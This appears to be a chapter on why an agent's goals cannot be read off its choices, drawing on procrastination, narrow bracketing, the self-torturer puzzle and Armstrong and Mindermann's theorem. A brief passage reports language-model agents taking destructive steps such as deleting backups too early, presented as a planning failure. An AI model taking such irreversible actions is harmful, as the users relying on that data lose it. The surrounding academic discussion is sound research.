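An agent may know exactly what its choices lead to and still fail to pursue one plan, because its preference between two later events changes as they come closer. This cannot happen with the discount factor γ from the last section. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 9 on day 7 is worth about 1.46 times as much as a reward of 5 on day 5, no matter which earlier day the agent compares them on. Economists call preferences that stay the same in this way time-consistent.

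In hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. A simple version gives a reward r that is D days away a value of r / (1 + D):

| Day of judgment | Value of 5 on day 5 | Value of 9 on day 7 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 9/8 = 1.13 | 9 |
| 3 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 9 |
| 4 | 5/2 = 2.50 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 5/1 = 5.00 | 9/3 = 3.00 | 5 |

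From day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 9, but on day 5 it takes the 5. An observer who sees only that final choice will conclude that the agent preferred the 5, although it preferred the 9 for more than half the time. Some algorithms for inferring goals now allow for this kind of discounting.

Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) describes the same reversal with imaginary lottery prizes. Offered $100 tomorrow or $115 a week later, a fair proportion of people chose the $100. When he moved both prizes a year later, most of those people switched to the $115. He also offered them $100 tomorrow or $140,000 in a year, and everyone chose to wait. Yet a person who discounted at a steady 15% a week would value the $140,000 at $97.69 today and should have taken the $100. Because the questions were informal and hypothetical, the answers illustrate the pattern but do not show how common it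 is.

### How postponement adds up

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, study a simpler kind of preference for the present, in which a person counts what happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a number β below 1. They also allow for ordinary discounting, which the examples here leave out. In February, she would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. But if β is 0.8, on April 1 the eight later hours count as 6.4, less than the seven now, so she puts the work off.

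Her choices also depend on how she expects to behave later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes she will stick to her present plans, and sophisticated if she correctly foresees that she will be tempted again. In their example, a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on four successive Saturdays. She must miss one of them to write a report, and β is one half.

On the first Saturday the naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which she counts as 2.5. She goes to the cinema and plans to write the report the following week. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with 4, which is half of 8, and puts the report off again. On the third she compares 8 with 6.5, which is half of 13, and puts it off once more, so she misses the best film. The sophisticated person also goes to the cinema on the first Saturday. On the second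 she foresees that she would put the report off on the third, so waiting would mean missing the film worth 13. She counts that as 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose today, so she writes the report that day.

In a second version, she has no report to write but has a coupon for only one of the films. The pleasure now comes at once, and her foresight works against her:

| | Time-consistent person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
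|---|---|---|---|
| Film she misses to write the report | Worth 3 | Worth 13 | Worth 5 |
| Film she sees with the coupon | Worth 13 | Worth 8 | Worth 3 |

The sophisticated person knows that she would use the coupon on the third Saturday rather than wait for the fourth, so she would use it on the second. She foresees that too, so she uses it on the first. She and the naive person have the same preferences among the four films and the same β, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do later. An observer might wrongly conclude from her choice that she doesn't much like the best film.

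The report has a deadline, so the naive person finishes it late. Without a deadline she may never finish. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models this with a task that takes effort once and brings a benefit every day afterwards. Suppose the woman with the Italian course needs one dull evening of revision to get started again. The effort counts as 10, every day after it would bring a benefit of 1, and β is 0.9. If she revises tonight, she counts the full 10. If she waits until tomorrow, she counts the effort as 9 and the lost day of benefit as 0.9, for a total of 9.9. So she plans to start tomorrow. The next evening the numbers are the same, and she makes the same plan. After 250 evenings she has lost benefits of 250 to avoid an effort of 10, though each postponement seemed to gain her only 0.1.

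If she were sophisticated, she would put the revision off for one day at most, because a two-day delay would weigh 9 + 1.8 = 10.8, which is worse than starting tonight. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a person who underestimates her future temptation even slightly will procrastinate severely on some tasks.

They also find that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones. A person picks the task with the greatest long-run benefit, but does it today only if its immediate cost is less than the cost of a short delay. Suppose that, with β still at 0.9, the woman could install a simple vocabulary app, at a cost of 5 and a benefit of 1 a day. Waiting a day would count as 4.5 for the discounted cost plus 0.9 for the lost benefit. The total of 5.4 is more than 5, so she would install it tonight. Suppose she could instead take a full course that costs 20 to begin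 and brings 1.5 a day. Over a year the course is clearly better, so she plans to take it. But starting it tomorrow counts as only 18 + 1.35 = 19.35, which is less than 20, so she never begins, and she doesn't install the app either. An observer might infer that she cares little about Italian, when she is doing nothing because she plans to take the better option.

### Short-sighted planning in machines

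If an agent aims at a distant result, its choices should carry information about how the world works, because it needs that information to get there. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind for programs that can pursue many different goals. They measure a goal's depth by the number of subgoals the program must achieve in order. An observer who sees how the program chooses between suitable goals can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

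√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest depth the program can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.75 for n = 2 and about 0.11 for n = 51.

The formula gives no useful limit for n = 1, so the researchers studied short-sighted agents separately. They considered a program that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, and proved that its choices are consistent with any value of P from 0 to 1. Nobody can recover even a partial account of how the world works from these choices, so they are no evidence that the program has any model of their long-term effects. This undermines the claim that it wants the chain, since an agent can hardly aim at a result it does not represent.

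The theorem covers only the true workings of an environment that the agent can observe completely, not the agent's beliefs about it. A short-sighted agent might have an excellent model of the world and not use it. People are also never this short-sighted, since even the woman watching television first finds the remote control so that she can start an episode.

Language models provide a case in which researchers can change how far an agent looks ahead and leave the rest of it alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had models answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network that always contained a route to the answer. They set "myopic traps", which are first moves that look best by themselves but lead to a part of the network with poor results. The researchers kept the model and the scoring the same and compared four ways of choosing a move:

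| Method | Took the trap on the first move | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the move that looks best now | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep several routes open, ranked by the same step scores | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look a few moves ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Simulate whole routes and plan again after each move | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Keeping more routes open made the models fall into the traps more often, because this method still ranked routes by how good each step looked. All the methods compared did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when the researchers forced the trap.

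An observer who inferred goals from the first move would attribute a different goal to the same model each time the researchers changed its search method. Wang and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by choosing one step at a time. In their example, the move that looks better leads to nothing, and the other leads to a reward that can be made as large as one likes. Even a planner that looks three steps ahead loses, in the worst case, at least 24 times the largest single reward in a 100-step task. The percentages come from experiments with models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so they don't show how often current models fall into such traps.

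Similar failures occur in practical tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that understand the overall objective but divide it into bad steps, such as deleting backups too early. Each step may look sensible when the agent takes it, and later steps can make the damage hard to undo. An observer who inferred that such an agent wanted to lose the data would mistake a planning error for a goal. But short-sightedness may not explain every failure. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked models' reasoning about moves in simple grid worlds and found that changes in a model's beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the move it preferred.

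### Whether such agents simply prefer the present

The chaining inference is right for some agents that care more about the present. If an agent discounts the future heavily but consistently, and foresees what its choices lead to, it prefers the chain it chooses to the alternatives, even though someone else may find that preference unwise.

The reply doesn't fit the two-key experiment well. A subject would have to discount the future by about 13% per press for 2 seconds saved now to outweigh 4 seconds lost over the next ten presses. At 6 seconds a press, a reward one minute away would then be worth about a quarter of its full value, and a reward ten minutes away almost nothing. Someone who discounted this steeply would be unlikely to sit through a ten-minute session to earn two or three dollars. A preference for the present also wouldn't explain why a hint about the delays changed many subjects'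 choices.

It also fails for some naive procrastinators. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who must do a task on one of three days, again with β at one half. Doing it on day 1 has no cost and brings a later reward of 1. Doing it on day 2 has a cost of 5 and brings a later reward of 8. Doing it on day 3 has a cost of 1 and brings no reward. On day 1 she values acting at once at 0.5 and acting on day 2 at 1.5, which is half of 8 − 5, so she waits. On day 2 she would have to bear a cost of 5 for a reward she now values at 4, so she waits again, and on day 3 she incurs a cost of 1 for nothing. She never preferred this outcome to doing the task on day 1. A consistent preference for the present doesn't explain it either, because she ends up with a cost and no reward when day 1 offered a reward at no cost.

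Herrnstein observes that the theory of rational choice allows a defender to assign her an unusual taste that fits what she did. But the same defence would work for any behaviour, including that of the trader who might simply like going in circles.

The hardest case is a person who foresees everything but whose preferences change over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that it is problematic in principle to say what is best for her, since she disagrees with herself at different times. They judge by what she would want from a distance, when no option is immediate. An observer may decline to favor either her wish in January to learn Italian or her wish on a Tuesday in May to watch an episode. But then the observer cannot say that she preferred the year of television, because she wanted to learn Italian when she paid for the course in January.

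## Choices judged one at a time

In the two-key experiment, each press changed how long later presses would take. People can also end up with a total they don't want when their choices don't affect one another, because they never add up the results. Economists call it narrow bracketing when someone makes each choice without considering how it combines with the others, and broad bracketing when she considers them together. The chaining inference assumes that a person evaluates her choices jointly, which a narrow bracketer doesn't do even if she knows exactly what each option brings.

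### Two bets on one page

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two choices at once, each between a sure amount and a gamble. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, restated the problem in pounds:

- Decision 1: either A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance to gain £10 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: either C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance to lose £10 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

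Both decisions were on the same page. People were told to examine both before choosing, and that all gains and losses would count. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss, so they choose A and D.

| Combination | Total result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Lose £5.10 for certain | −£5.10 |
| A and D | 25% chance to gain £2.40, 75% chance to lose £7.60 | −£5.10 |
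| B and C | 25% chance to gain £2.50, 75% chance to lose £7.50 | −£5.00 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance to gain £10, 37.5% chance of no change, 56.25% chance to lose £10 | −£5.00 |

B and C together are the same gamble as A and D together, with 10 pence added to both outcomes. Economists call this dominance, and anyone who prefers more money to less would choose B and C over A and D, whatever their attitude to risk.

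Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people in a London laboratory and with a representative sample of the US population. They showed some people the four combinations instead of the two separate decisions:

| Study | Stakes | Chose A and D, decisions shown separately | Chose A and D, combinations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Small, real | 60% | |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Large, hypothetical | 73% | 0% |
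| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, real | 28% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, hypothetical | 34% | |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Large, hypothetical | 54% | |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, survey | Large, hypothetical | 66% | 6% |

Suppose an observer applies the chaining inference to someone who chose A over B and D over C. The observer adds up the results correctly, but would almost certainly be wrong to conclude that she prefers this total to the alternatives, since hardly anyone chooses it when they can see it. Showing people the combined result of their choices can also serve as a general test for larger goals.

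In another pair of decisions, people chose between no change and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and also between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Declining the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, which is worse than the even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100 that the opposite choices give. About half the respondents made the worse pair of choices when they saw the decisions separately, and 29% still chose it when they saw the combinations, so narrow bracketing explains only part of the mistake here. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation for the 29%.

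They estimated from the survey that people made about 89% of their decisions with narrow brackets. This figure assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, but another calculation allowed tastes to vary in any way. It compared two groups of respondents who faced the same combinations of options, divided up differently, and showed that at most a third of their choices could have come from broad bracketers. Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to cause narrow bracketing, since respondents who were good at mathematics did not bracket significantly more broadly.

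People may simply prefer to treat risks separately. This can make sense when they will learn the results of two bets at different times, because they may care about each piece of news as it arrives. Rabin and Weizsäcker reply that this defence does not apply to their experiment, because people learned both results together.

### Why almost any attitude to risk leads to a worse total

The example of the two bets relies on people being cautious about gains and bold about losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a narrow bracketer with almost any other attitude to risk can also end up with a dominated total. Their proof uses a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. It also uses her risk premium, which is the gamble's average result minus the certainty equivalent, or what she would give up on average to avoid the risk.

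Their Proposition 1 concerns a gamble and a second gamble that adds the same amount to every outcome of the first. If the person's risk premiums for the two differ by more than δ, there is a pair of independent choices in which bracketing narrowly gives her a total that another combination beats by δ.

Suppose she values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £40, and an even chance of £1,000 or £1,100 at £1,045. Her risk premium is £10 for the small gamble and £5 for the large one, a common pattern in which people mind a given risk less when they have more. Now offer her two choices:

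- the small gamble or £41 for certain
- the large gamble or £1,044 for certain

She takes the £41 and the large gamble, so she ends up with £1,041 or £1,141. With the opposite choices she would have had £1,044 or £1,144, so she has lost £3 whatever happens.

The general proof has the same structure. Call the gamble L and the shifted version L′, with an amount x added to each outcome. Write CE for the certainty equivalent and π for the risk premium, and suppose that π(L′) is the larger premium. Offer her L′ or slightly more than its certainty equivalent, CE(L′) + ε, and also L or slightly less than its certainty equivalent, CE(L) − ε. She takes the sure amount in the first choice and the gamble in the second, for a total of L + CE(L′) + ε. The opposite choices would give her L′ + CE(L) − ε, which is better by

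x + CE(L) − CE(L′) − 2ε = π(L′) − π(L) − 2ε

Since ε can be as small as we like, she can lose nearly the whole difference between the premiums. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, B is D with £10 added to each outcome, and the loss is 10 pence.

The only people who escape are those whose risk premium stays the same however much one adds to a gamble. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it includes people who care only about averages. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* gives a more general condition, which also covers choices about things other than money. An observer can never tell from someone's choices whether she brackets narrowly or broadly exactly when her preferences are additive, so that for any two bundles X and Y

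U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

If an agent's preferences are additive, the best total consists of the best option in each choice. The chaining inference would then give the right answer even if the agent had never thought about the total. An observer who relies on this has to show that the choices don't interact in the agent's preferences, which is implausible for most large goals. For example, half a language course probably has much less than half the value of a whole one.

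Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that a person who considers the total can still make a dominated pair of choices if they give even a little weight to each choice by itself. Using the risk attitudes they estimated from the survey, they calculate that someone could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices with stakes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. These results show that costly pairs exist, but they don't show how often people face them.

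### What a refused bet reveals

Many people would refuse a coin toss in which they lose $10 or gain $11. Economists traditionally explain this by saying that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that this explanation has absurd consequences if people judge every bet by its effect on their total wealth.

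Suppose she would refuse this bet no matter how rich she was. Let one unit be the average value to her of each dollar in the last $10 she owns.

1. Since she refuses the bet, the next $11 are worth no more to her than the last $10. On average, each of those next dollars is worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
2. She would also refuse the bet if she were $11 richer. The following $11 are therefore worth, per dollar, at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before them, and so on for every further block of $11.
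3. After 20 blocks, or $220, an extra dollar is worth at most 3/20 of a unit. After 80 blocks, or $880, it is worth about 1/2,000.
4. The values of all these blocks, however many there are, add up to at most 11 × (10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 110 units. No prize can be worth more than that to her.
5. In the other direction, each block of $11 that she might lose is worth at least a tenth more than the block above it. The first nine blocks, or $99, are worth at least 11 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁸), or about 149 units.

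She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount of money at all. Rabin's theorem gives similar results for other bets:

| If she always refuses an even chance to… | she also refuses an even chance to… |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any amount |

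The theorem applies even when we know about her refusals only at some levels of wealth. Suppose she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, and extra dollars never become more valuable to her as her wealth grows. Then with $340,000 she would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Since almost nobody would refuse the large bets, people who refuse the small ones can't be judging them by total wealth. Rabin suggests that people dislike losses much more than they like gains of the same size, and that they tend to judge each risk by itself. He discusses how a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets would gain $5,000 on average, with only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

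Suppose someone offers this colleague one such bet a day for a hundred days, and he refuses each time. An observer who applied the chaining inference to these hundred refusals would conclude that he prefers no money to an almost certain gain of several thousand dollars, although he has said the opposite.

Economists have disagreed about what the theorem refutes. Rabin and Weizsäcker mention that several of them blame the assumption that people care about their final wealth rather than about gains and losses. Someone who cares about gains and losses could refuse the small bet without absurd consequences. But Rabin and Weizsäcker add that almost all the evidence for such preferences comes from people judging gains and losses one choice at a time. So the evidence does not show what those people would want from a longer series.

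### How people bracket

The two-bet problem can rule out broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing, because a narrow bracketer could choose any of the four combinations, depending on their taste for risk. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed an experiment that could rule out either. Each person made five decisions, some with two parts, and was paid for one decision picked at random. The payment depended only on the total from that decision's parts.

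Ellis and Freeman applied the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles, to the choices in two ways. To test for narrow bracketing, they treated each part of a decision as a separate purchase. To test for broad bracketing, they added up what a person chose in all the parts and compared the total with every other total she could have had. They prove that each kind of bracketing can explain a person's choices exactly when the corresponding test finds no cycle. Neither test requires knowing what she likes.

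One of the three experiments did specify what people should want. Subjects bought imaginary apples and oranges and earned, in dollars,

0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

This formula rewards a balanced basket. In one decision, a subject had 8 tokens for a shop where apples cost 2 tokens and oranges 1, and 24 for another where both cost 2.

| | First shop | Second shop | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
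| Best choice in each shop separately | 1 apple, 6 oranges | 6 apples, 6 oranges | 7 apples, 12 oranges | $14.93 |
| Best choice for the total | 8 oranges | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges | $16.00 |

A narrow bracketer buys a reasonable mixture in each shop and loses about a dollar, while a broad bracketer buys only oranges where oranges are cheap and balances them with purchases in the other shop. Across all the two-part decisions in this experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad ones.

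In the other two experiments, subjects divided money between two risky assets or between two strangers. Across all three experiments, 40–43% of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman also classified each subject by the pattern that best described their choices, allowing for how easily each pattern fits by chance. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%.

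The experiment with strangers shows why an observer needs to know how someone brackets before inferring anything from a single choice. In one part of a decision, subjects divided $16 between two people. The narrow bracketers divided it almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25. The broad bracketers gave one person $14 and the other $2. In the other part, they gave the first person nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. Both groups valued equality, but an observer who saw only the $14 and $2 would have concluded that the broad bracketers didn't. The average division of the $16 across all subjects, $6.80 and $9.20, might also suggest that they didn't care much about equality.

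Forgetting to look at the whole decision is not the only reason people bracket narrowly. In follow-up experiments online, Ellis and Freeman encouraged subjects to examine both parts of each decision. More subjects did, but this had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had looked at enough information to bracket broadly.

These tests cover choices a person faces at the same time. Extending them to choices spread over months is harder, because the person's preferences may change and she may mispredict her own behaviour. Ellis and Freeman do describe an experiment on choices over time, by Gneezy and Potters (1997), in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided one period at a time than when they decided for three periods in advance. An observer could therefore judge the same person more or less cautious depending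 on how often she had to decide.

### Differences too small to notice

A narrow bracketer gets a bad total because she leaves something out of each choice. A person may also leave something out because it is too small to notice in a single choice. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this with someone who likes one cube of sugar in her coffee and dislikes five. She is offered a row of 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

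Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option x has a value u(x), and the person prefers one option to another only when the difference exceeds a threshold t:

she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t

Her preferences never form a cycle, because if x beats y by more than t, and y beats z by more than t, then x beats z by more than 2t. But her indifference does not carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose she notices only differences greater than half a cube. She is then indifferent between the first cup and the 51st, and between the 51st and the 101st, but she prefers the first to the 101st. She is also indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, so an observer who compares only those will never discover that she cares about sugar.

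A small payment turns her indifference into circular preferences. If she is offered a cent for each swap to the next cup, she prefers to swap, because she can't taste any difference. After 400 swaps she has $4 and a cup of coffee with five cubes of sugar. If she would have paid $5 to avoid that cup, she would rather have her first cup and no money, although she preferred every swap.

Tversky looked for such circles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell:

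| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, while the prizes were written as numbers. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, and the better chance when the difference was obvious. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a. Most of his subjects tended to choose this way over many repetitions, and some found this hard to believe when he told them afterwards.

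Tversky picked his eight subjects from a group of eighteen because they had shown signs of circular choices in a first session, so the experiment does not show how common such choices are. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a stricter statistical test and found that only one subject's circular choices were clearly more than chance variation. The original evidence is therefore weaker than its fame suggests, though Tversky's rule remains a plausible account of how circular choices can arise. Researchers now look for them in language models too.

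An observer who saw only the choices between neighbours would infer that Tversky's typical subject prefers a to e. The inference would be wrong, even though each choice was genuine and the subject correctly foresaw its result. She ignored the difference in chances in each of the four choices, but together those differences are large enough to matter.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn used the same structure in a puzzle about rationality, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it back. At the start of each week he can try out all the settings before the dial returns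 to where it was.

He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he wants the money, so each week he seems to have a good reason to advance. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Quinn thinks most of us are in a similar position, for instance because we like to eat but also care about how we look.

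The puzzle is harder for the chaining inference than the earlier cases because the self-torturer already has foresight and correct beliefs. He learns from weekly trials what the high settings feel like, and he knows that he will get the same offer again. An observer would still be wrong to conclude from 1,000 voluntary advances that he wanted to end up in agony with $10 million. Philosophers disagree about which part of the inference is wrong.

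### Whether some step must be a mistake

One answer is that he must have made a mistake at some point. If each setting, together with the money, has a definite value to him, the change in value from the first setting to the last is the sum of the changes at the 1,000 steps. That total is negative, so at least one step must have made him worse off.

Suppose that setting k is as bad for him as losing 20 × k² dollars. Each advance brings him $10,000. The first adds pain as bad as losing $20. The 250th adds pain as bad as losing $9,980, so it is still worth taking, but for the 251st the figure is $10,020. He should therefore stop at setting 250, where he is the equivalent of $1.25 million better off than at the start. At setting 500 his net gain is zero, and at setting 1,000 he is the equivalent of $10 million worse off than if he had never agreed. The 251st advance leaves him the equivalent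 of only $20 worse off, so understandably neither he nor an observer notices the harm.

*The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in Michael Huemer's book *Paradox Lost*, argues that a step can increase the self-torturer's pain by an amount he can't detect, and that this harm can outweigh a benefit he can detect. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest how he could find evidence of the increase, in an argument that Tenenbaum and Raffman describe and criticise in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. During a trial period, he describes each setting many times, in random order, with words such as "slightly painful". He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, since the first and last differ so clearly. He should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting and weigh it against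 the money.

On this view, a person's real preferences form a single ranking, and step 4 of the chaining inference is sound. Step 2 is wrong, because at least once he chose something worse by his own standards. The observer can deduce that the record contains a mistake but can't find it by looking at the choices one by one.

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore gave a related answer in 2006. They argue that if no step makes any perceptible difference, the description of the puzzle contradicts itself, because the whole series does make one. If each step makes a small perceptible difference, they think people ignore it by using a rule like that of Tversky's subjects, who disregarded chances when they looked alike. In that case, the observer should treat each local preference as provisional, because a rational person who learns where the rule leads will revise some of her choices.

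Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. How often he would use certain words at other times doesn't prove that he feels any difference at this moment. They also describe a case in which no step is worse than another. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. Smoking twenty a day for 27 years would bring the total risk to about 86%. If the smoker's preferences are stable, the standard theory of rational choice seems to allow her only to smoke always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it more plausible that she could reasonably smoke a few and then quit.

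Their other objection concerns a one-time offer. A man called Barry has a back that hurts as much as the device would at the setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000, once only, for an injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. It seems reasonable for him to accept, but if going one setting higher is a mistake for the self-torturer, accepting should be a mistake for Barry too.

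This objection seems weaker once we fill in the numbers. In the example above, the first bad step costs the self-torturer only $20 overall, and few people could trust their intuition about Barry to within $20. The objection is stronger if the steps would do much greater harm, or if we think Barry should accept at any level of pain.

### Single moments and whole projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the self-torturer's weekly preferences and his preference about the whole can both be reasonable. He would never pick the last setting if he were choosing among all 1,001, but he has good reason to accept any one advance by itself. They compare his aim of avoiding agony to what they call a vague project, such as writing a book. A writer has to work on many afternoons when she would rather do something else, but no single afternoon off prevents her from finishing. To be rational, she has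 to work often enough to write the book, though not on any particular afternoon. Likewise, the self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, though not at any particular setting.

They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia. Each week he forgets the earlier steps, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony. His record of choices looks the same as the original self-torturer's, but he has never had the chance to form a plan about the series of offers.

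If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, step 4 of the chaining inference is false even for a rational agent who makes no mistakes. Her preference for each step doesn't determine her preference about the whole, and her preference about the whole doesn't determine her preference for each step. An observer who wants to know whether the author intends to write the book has to find out what her projects are, because her intention can't be inferred from her choices on individual afternoons, however many of them the observer understands correctly.

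Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails both for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. If vague projects are only examples of the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, he says they give us no special reason to change the theory of rational choice. In the sorites, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing all the grains one by one does. We already know that something is wrong with this step-by-step reasoning, although philosophers disagree about what it is. Elson's objection would not support the chaining inference, because an observer who reasons from each preferred step to the whole is using the same suspect form of argument.

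Quinn himself advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has tried to explain why this could be rational for someone whose preferences really are circular. She argues that people not only compare options but also sort them into categories such as "good" and "terrible". The self-torturer may prefer each setting to the one before it, so comparisons alone never give him a reason to stop. But he can see that some outcomes are terrible while others within his reach are not, and a rational agent will avoid a terrible one. Neighbouring settings usually fall into the same category, so choices between them reveal almost nothing about how he would classify the end of the series.

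The Italian course is similar. Missing one evening of exercises would not noticeably affect whether the woman learns the language, so on each of the 250 evenings she could correctly think that one more episode would do no noticeable harm. If Huemer is right, she may have chosen wrongly on some evenings, because a tiny loss of Italian can outweigh forty minutes of pleasure. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, each choice may have been reasonable by itself, and she failed only by not doing the exercises on enough evenings. She may also have sorted the possible years as Andreou describes, counting a year in which she learns Italian as good and a year in which she gives up as a waste, but none of her choices between an episode and a set of exercises would have shown this.

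## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from a mistake

Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer makes a mistake, but they agree about what he does each week. Watching him in other situations would not alone settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove what Armstrong argued on LessWrong, that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour is consistent with any goal unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans.

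A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with an agent whose policy is π when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem.

We can also put the problem in terms of probabilities. To work out how likely a policy is for an agent with reward function R, the observer has to add up over all the planners the agent might have:

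P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The observer can learn π from the record, but not P(p), the probability that the agent has planner p. Without P(p), the observer cannot calculate the sum. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Researchers already knew of two milder problems with inferring rewards. The first is that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the ranking stays the same. The second is that quite different reward functions may make the same behaviour best in one environment. For example, someone who never buys pears may dislike them, or may live where no shop sells them. An observer can solve the second problem by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. If the agent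 makes mistakes, a new environment doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may make new mistakes there.

### An agent with two buttons

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent simple enough to specify completely. The agent can press a left button or a right button, and an outsider can press a third button, X. The agent starts by pressing the left button repeatedly, and switches to the other button whenever the outsider presses X. After many turns, it shuts off.

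Suppose it makes 100 presses in all, and the outsider presses X once, after the 40th. At least three goals seem natural:

| What the agent might want | What pressing X does | Score for 40 left and 60 right presses |
|---|---|---|
| Presses of the left button | Overrides its goal, like coercive brain surgery | 40 |
| Presses of the right button | Frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation | 60 |
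| Presses of the left button until someone presses X, then of the right, and so on | Changes what it enjoys | 100 |

Three observers who each accepted a different one of these accounts would predict the same presses but disagree about how to help. The first would keep everyone away from X, the second would press it at once, and the third would see no reason to do either.

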